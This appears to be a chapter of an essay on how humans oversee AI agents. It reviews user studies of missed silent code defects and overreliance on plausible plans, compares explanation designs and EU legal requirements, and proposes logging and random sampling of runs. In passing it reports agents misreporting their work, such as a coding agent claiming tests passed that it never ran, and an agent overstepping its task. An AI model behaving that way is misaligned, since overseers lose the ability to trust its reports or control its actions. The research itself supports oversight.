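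Participants tended to check whatever was easy to verify. Nine of the 12 participants checked calculations, and some of them then missed an error elsewhere. In the aquarium task, someone could confirm that 8*a* + 4*y* − 249 equals $171 without checking where *y* came from.

These results are tentative. With so few participants, the range of plausible effects includes zero for both accuracy and speed, and barely excludes zero for confidence in wrongly accepted answers. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. The agents ran on GPT-4o in the display comparison and GPT-5 in the final study. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors, but people may read the displays similarly.

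### Silent defects in code

Giving people all the detail doesn't solve the problem either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to run automatic checks, and the instructions warned them that these covered only basic functions.

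For each participant, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed the checks in two others. In the remaining two, its code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

How often people fixed the defect varied widely by task. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. In a task to merge overlapping class times, the code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged classes that ran back to back. Only 1 of 12 people fixed this. Yet average confidence was above 4 out of 5 in both tasks.

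The description "The code merges overlapping classes" would be true but would hide the defect. Every participant could read the code on the screen, which contained all the detail they needed, but most didn't know which part to question.

The researchers traced how far each attempt at checking got. Of the 71 tasks:

- in 65, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks
- in 40, they checked something related to the task's requirements
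- in 35, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect
- in 30, they recognised the defect
- in 26, they fixed it

Participants fixed the other two defects in a different way. In 23 tasks, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In the billing task, a more useful test was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

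People who missed a defect usually felt sure of their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 tasks. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent longer on tasks where they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8). Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have used those pauses to read and think, though the study can't confirm this.

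Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but more of the checks were relevant. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Visible failures also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. People fixed half of the silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That last figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

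The study didn't compare different levels of explanation, and its tasks were much smaller than real software projects. Programming skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. But the study shows that people can be active and confident, and have plenty of detail, yet still miss important defects.

### What developers read in practice

Interviews suggest that developers often rely on high-level information even when more is available. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Participants rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, many used shortcuts:

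- treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming outputs and summaries for anything that looked wrong
- trusting the agent when they didn't know the subject well

One developer said he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. This is risky because coding agents dropped about 28% of their planned steps in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study. Passing tests are better evidence than a plan, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, code with silent defects passed its tests.

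The shortcuts can still be sensible. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they divided work into small pieces, which made it easier to check, and that they checked prototypes less closely. Another participant read and approved every line of serious production code, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. People read more detail when a mistake would do more harm, which is consistent with a value-of-information calculation.

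Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners in summer 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 74% reported reviewing the agent's changes by hand, and 67% reported checking its reasoning or logs. Yet 42% of those who answered a later question said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. More than half (58%) wanted permanent records or audit logs. People may want a full record for when something goes wrong without wanting to read it every day.

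People also read permission requests selectively. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. Some looked mainly at one detail, such as the file name (32%) or the command (25%). A third had become less careful over time. People paid more attention to requests to write or delete files, which makes sense, but a harmful action can also look routine.

People may overestimate how careful they are in surveys like this. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When the agent overstepped its task, the participants had explicitly approved most of the actions involved.

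### Where the results agree

Across these studies, detail helped most when it let people compare the agent's work with something they already knew. The operators in Mercado's study could compare a recommendation with the commander's intentions, and a programmer who understands refunds can predict the correct balance before running the code. Without such a standard, extra detail gives people more to look at but no way to tell which part is wrong. This could explain why participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study noticed fewer large mistakes when they could see the model.

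The most consistent finding across the two experiments with recent agents is that participants were often sure of wrong answers, whether they were judging web searches or code. A better-organised display made this worse. Neither experiment supports using an overseer's confidence as evidence that the oversight worked.

The findings on time are less consistent. People took longest with the most successful shorter display, and programmers who found defects also spent longer. The combined interface, however, helped people catch errors sooner but not catch more of them. Time alone is a poor measure of oversight because someone may take longer when they are checking carefully or when the display is confusing.

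### Why a sensible plan invites overreliance

When participants in the display comparison accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave, cited by six of the 12, was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." That may well have been true, because someone using the same plan could also have got the right answer.

An invented example shows why a sensible plan is such weak evidence. Suppose an agent's answers are right 70% of the time. Its plan looks sensible in 98% of the runs that end in a right answer and 90% of those that end in a wrong one. After seeing a sensible plan, an overseer should update the odds that the answer is right as follows:

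new odds = old odds × (0.98 / 0.90).

The odds that the answer is right rise from about 2.33 (70 to 30) to about 2.54, so the probability rises from 70% to only about 72%. The increase is small because the plan would probably have looked good even if the answer were wrong.

Now suppose the explanation reports whether the agent estimated a price. It reports an estimate in 5% of runs with right answers and 40% of runs with wrong ones. When it reports one, the odds that the answer is right fall to 2.33 × (0.05 / 0.40), or about 0.29, which is a probability of about 23%. This short statement is much more useful than the whole plan because it is far more common when the answer is wrong.

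High-level explanations are most likely to mislead overseers about errors in execution. Agents can often write a good plan and then miss a page, guess a number or leave a box unticked, and none of these mistakes changes how the plan reads. An overseer who would have chosen the same plan may also feel that they have checked the work when they have only agreed with the approach.

A plan can still expose errors in the approach. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the process had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. Other participants found the checklist confusing because it separated the facts from the process that produced them.

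A list of requirements and assumptions can also lead to overreliance. In the final study, one participant accepted an answer after deciding that the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Two others were suspicious when a list contained few or no assumptions, because they thought the overview was probably missing something. Their suspicion was reasonable, since an agent that guesses a price without recording the guess would produce a shorter list.

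## Who or what should set the level

Someone has to decide whether an overseer sees the agent's assumptions and how much else to show. The designer could fix this in advance, the system could adapt to each overseer, or overseers could open more detail when they want it. A separate tool could also write the explanation from the log, and the law could set a minimum level of detail.

### A level for each role

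*A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) assigns a level of explanation to each of three roles. Developers get explanations in terms of the programming language, which helps them find bugs. Designers get explanations in terms of the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, so they can check the agent against its requirements. End users get explanations in terms of the task. The framework is for BDI agents, the goal-based kind in Winikoff's coffee example.

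A logger attached to each agent records events such as a new goal or a failed action. Mapping rules build higher-level events from these, which a second program turns into sentences. When someone asks why an event happened, the second program looks for the events that caused it. At the developers' level, it gives the nearest goal. At the designers' level, it goes back one cause at a time, from action to intention to goal.

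A fixed level is predictable. The designer can test it before release, and everyone in the same role reads the same account of a run. Roles also reflect differences in what people can do, since a developer, unlike a family, can change the code.

But people in the same role can face different decisions. A family from Oregon and a family from Seattle are both end users, yet the residency assumption is decisive only for the Seattle family. Yan and colleagues partly allow for this by letting anyone ask for an explanation at any level, but their prototype covers only the developers' and designers' levels. A family would need the end users' level, which is probably the hardest to build because someone has to supply knowledge of the task, such as the fact that residents pay a different price. The mapping rules can also leave out information, since a failed search will appear at the higher levels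 only if someone wrote a rule for it.

### Adapting to the person

Sreedharan and colleagues' rover gave the newcomer and the engineer different explanations, and each got the fact they were missing. The method chose each explanation based on the person's question. Other systems would have to guess what a person is missing from something easier to measure, such as experience.

*Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation on different gaming expertise levels* (Zhou, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether matching the amount of information in explanations to people's expertise helps. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, 42 people worked with an agent that gave less or more detailed explanations. Zhou divided them into three levels of expertise based on how often they played video games and how well they did in a practice task. The study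 found no evidence that matching improved their experience. People who found the task more demanding were less satisfied with the explanations.

This is only weak evidence against adaptation. With an average of 14 people per level, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and skill at video games is a poor measure of what someone knows about a rescue.

A system could also adapt to how much time people have. In *Levels of explanation*, Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024) had 60 students steer a robot around obstacles to reach simulated patients. The robot explained the manoeuvre either continuously, in detail or briefly, or in a single short briefing beforehand. Half the students had 70 seconds for each obstacle and the rest had no limit. Under time pressure, both kinds of continuous explanation beat the single briefing on completion time, collisions and trust, although the researchers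 had expected the brief continuous version to work best. With no time limit, the detailed version did best on collisions and wrong movements.

The two brief versions had the same level of detail, so timing mattered as well as level. But the students were following the robot's instructions rather than checking them, so the study can't show which version would expose a mistake.

My main worry about adaptation would apply even if it worked well on average: it makes omissions harder to notice.

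If the system wrongly classifies a user as an expert and leaves out the residency assumption as too obvious, the user can't tell that someone else would have seen it. Two people reviewing the same run could also disagree just because they read different accounts of it. A safer design would adapt the wording and order to each user but show everyone the same assumptions.

### Opening detail on demand

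The overseer usually knows best which decision they face. An interface that starts with a short account, which the overseer can expand into steps and screenshots, lets them spend their time where they have doubts without permanently hiding anything. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, similarly treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas the overseer of an ordinary program mainly gives commands.

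This approach has the same weakness as follow-up questions, because people open detail only when they suspect something. Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier search-and-rescue study that compared always explaining, explaining on request, letting users look information up, and never explaining. The best strategy was for the robot to volunteer a moderate amount of information. The opening screen therefore needs to include whatever the overseer wouldn't think to ask about, which a summary of the plan usually leaves out.

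### A separate tool that reads the log

A tool that works from the log doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of its actions. Such a tool could have flagged the coding agent that reported passing tests it had never run. Yan and colleagues' framework works from the log, and it also fixes levels by role.

It has an advantage over a tool for language-model agents. A BDI program chooses its actions using explicit goals and beliefs, so its log can record the actual reasons. A language-model agent's log records its tool calls, and any reasons it contains are usually text the agent wrote. A tool reading that log can show that no test ran, but to explain why, it has to guess or repeat the agent's account. Yan and colleagues think their framework could extend to language-model agents, but they haven't built that version.

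Someone still has to choose the level at which a separate tool reports. The tool's independence helps more with false explanations than with omissions.

### What the law requires

Unlike the other four answers, a law can bind a company that would prefer to reveal less. The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested very good credit.

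The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A court in Vienna asked what that meant. Its expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the disclosed information.

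The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that standard, and the company must give an explanation even if its system is complex. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

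This comes close to choosing the level by the decision the explanation serves. The Court reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the result, and a page of algebra doesn't help most people do that. It also said that if the score used to refuse CK differed from the one she was shown, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference, which is a contrastive explanation.

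However, an explanation based on varying one person's data can miss faults that affect everyone. If the formula treats everyone's postcode wrongly, CK may learn only that a different postcode would have helped her. Finding the fault takes many cases or access to the formula. The Court did provide for fuller disclosure to the supervisory authority or a court. A company must give them the information if it claims that it contains trade secrets or other people's data, and they decide how much the person should see. Austria couldn't keep its general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

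### The person affected and the overseer

CK was affected by the decision but didn't oversee the system. Suppose an employee of the phone company could override the score. CK needs to know which of her data counted against her. The employee also needs to know how often such scores are wrong and whether this case looks unusual. The EU's AI Act addresses these needs separately, in provisions set out on the European Commission's pages for Articles 13, 14 and 86.

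| Provision | Who it serves | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer, meaning the organisation using the system | Instructions covering accuracy, known risks, interpreting the output and, where relevant, the logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
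| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer | The means to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output and intervene | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | A clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect until December 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the dates when Articles 13 and 14 begin to apply. The earlier date is for systems classed as high-risk because of their uses, which are listed in Annex III of the Act, and the later date is for systems covered by EU product laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

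The date for Article 86 comes from the *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The article depends on rules for classifying systems as high-risk that don't apply until December 2027, so its effect before then is unclear. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

Leaving the level to the law is difficult because general wording can't identify the decisive factor in a particular case. Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and a company could satisfy a reasonable reading of that while omitting the one assumption that mattered. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of overreliance.

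These provisions probably won't help the aquarium family, since a wrong estimate of ticket savings is hardly a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The family members oversee the agent themselves and bear the cost if it is wrong.

### A procedure in six steps

The five answers work better in combination, because each suits a different part of the job:

1. The designer lists the decisions open to the overseer.
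2. The designer keeps every distinction that could change one of those decisions.
3. The system answers the foil that the overseer asks about.
4. A separate tool always shows assumptions, failed searches and unverified outcomes, even if nobody asks.
5. The software running the agent keeps a log that the agent did not write.
6. The company responsible for the agent examines a random sample of runs in full detail.

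The first two steps apply the value of information and depend on someone foreseeing what could matter. The fourth is a safeguard for when nobody foresees it. The fifth and sixth are for factors the agent didn't report or didn't know about. A law could require the log and the sampling without specifying the right level for every task.

### Applying it to the aquarium

The family has to decide whether to accept the $171 figure and whether to buy the pass. The $249 pass is cheaper if the twelve tickets average more than $20.75 each.

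The designer can now test each distinction against both decisions. The table changes one thing at a time, and the resident discount is invented.

| What might be different | Saving from the pass | Changes the figure? | Changes the purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A youth ticket costs $28 | $183 | Yes | No |
| Residents pay $5 less per ticket | $111 | Yes | No |
| The family gets 20% off by booking early | $87 | Yes | No |
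| A state benefit card reduces tickets to $5 | −$189 | Yes | Yes |
| The agent looked up the pass before the tickets | $171 | No | No |

If the family only wants to know what to buy, the benefit card is the only distinction that matters, because the pass would still be cheaper with the first three changes combined. If they want an accurate figure, the explanation needs the first four rows. In either case, it can leave out the order of the searches.

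A suitable opening explanation might read:

> The saving is about $171 over four visits. The agent found no youth price and guessed $25. It used non-resident prices without asking where you live. It did not check discounts for early booking or state benefit cards.

That takes 38 words. If the family then asks why the figure isn't $183, the system can point to the guessed youth price. The other warnings should stay on the screen, because that answer won't mention residency.

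The agent may not detect that it made an assumption about residency, since it only left a box alone. A log of clicks wouldn't show this either. The log must also store the page, so that the tool can list any options the agent left at their defaults. If the agent never opened the page about benefit cards, the tool will still miss that discount unless the designer has already put it on the list.

### How many runs to examine

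Random sampling doesn't depend on anything looking wrong. Suppose a hidden fault affects a share *f* of runs, and a reviewer who examines an affected run in full notices the fault with probability *d*. The chance of finding it at least once in *n* randomly chosen runs is

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

If the fault affects 5% of runs and the reviewer always notices it, reviewing 59 runs gives a 95% chance of finding it. If the reviewer notices it only half the time, the number rises to 119. A fault that affects 1% of runs requires reviewing 299 runs, even if the reviewer always notices it.

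Sampling is most efficient for faults that occur nearly every time, which human-style explanations tend to omit as too ordinary to mention. The agent consistently treated the family as non-residents on the aquarium's website, so a reviewer who knew about resident prices could have found the problem in one or two runs. A purely random sample is too slow for finding rare faults with serious consequences, so the company should also examine more of the high-stakes runs. The family can't do any of this with a single task, so whoever supplies the agent has to do it.

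### Which steps researchers have tested

| Step | Closest test so far | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| List decisions and keep the distinctions that matter | People preferred more detail in general statements when a decision depended on it. | Whether overseers catch more errors when a designer chooses the detail this way |
| Answer the foil | Contrastive answers were shorter than full ones and earned more trust. | Whether they help overseers notice faults |
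| Always show assumptions, failed searches and unverified outcomes | Displays of requirements and assumptions had mixed results in small studies. | A list drawn from the log instead of the agent's own account |
| Keep an independent log | Researchers used coding agents' logs to find false claims in their reports. | Whether ordinary users make better decisions with such a log |
| Examine a random sample | Researchers have checked samples of agents' work by hand. | Whether routine sampling finds hidden faults at a reasonable cost |

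The full procedure is a proposal, and the evidence for its parts doesn't show that they work together. A useful experiment would give some overseers the ordinary trace and others an explanation built by following the first five steps. Researchers would plant several kinds of error, such as guessed prices, missed pages and false claims of success, and measure how often overseers caught each kind. The experiment should run for several weeks, because people who read a list of assumptions carefully on the first day may skim it by the twentieth, as many developers already do with permission requests.
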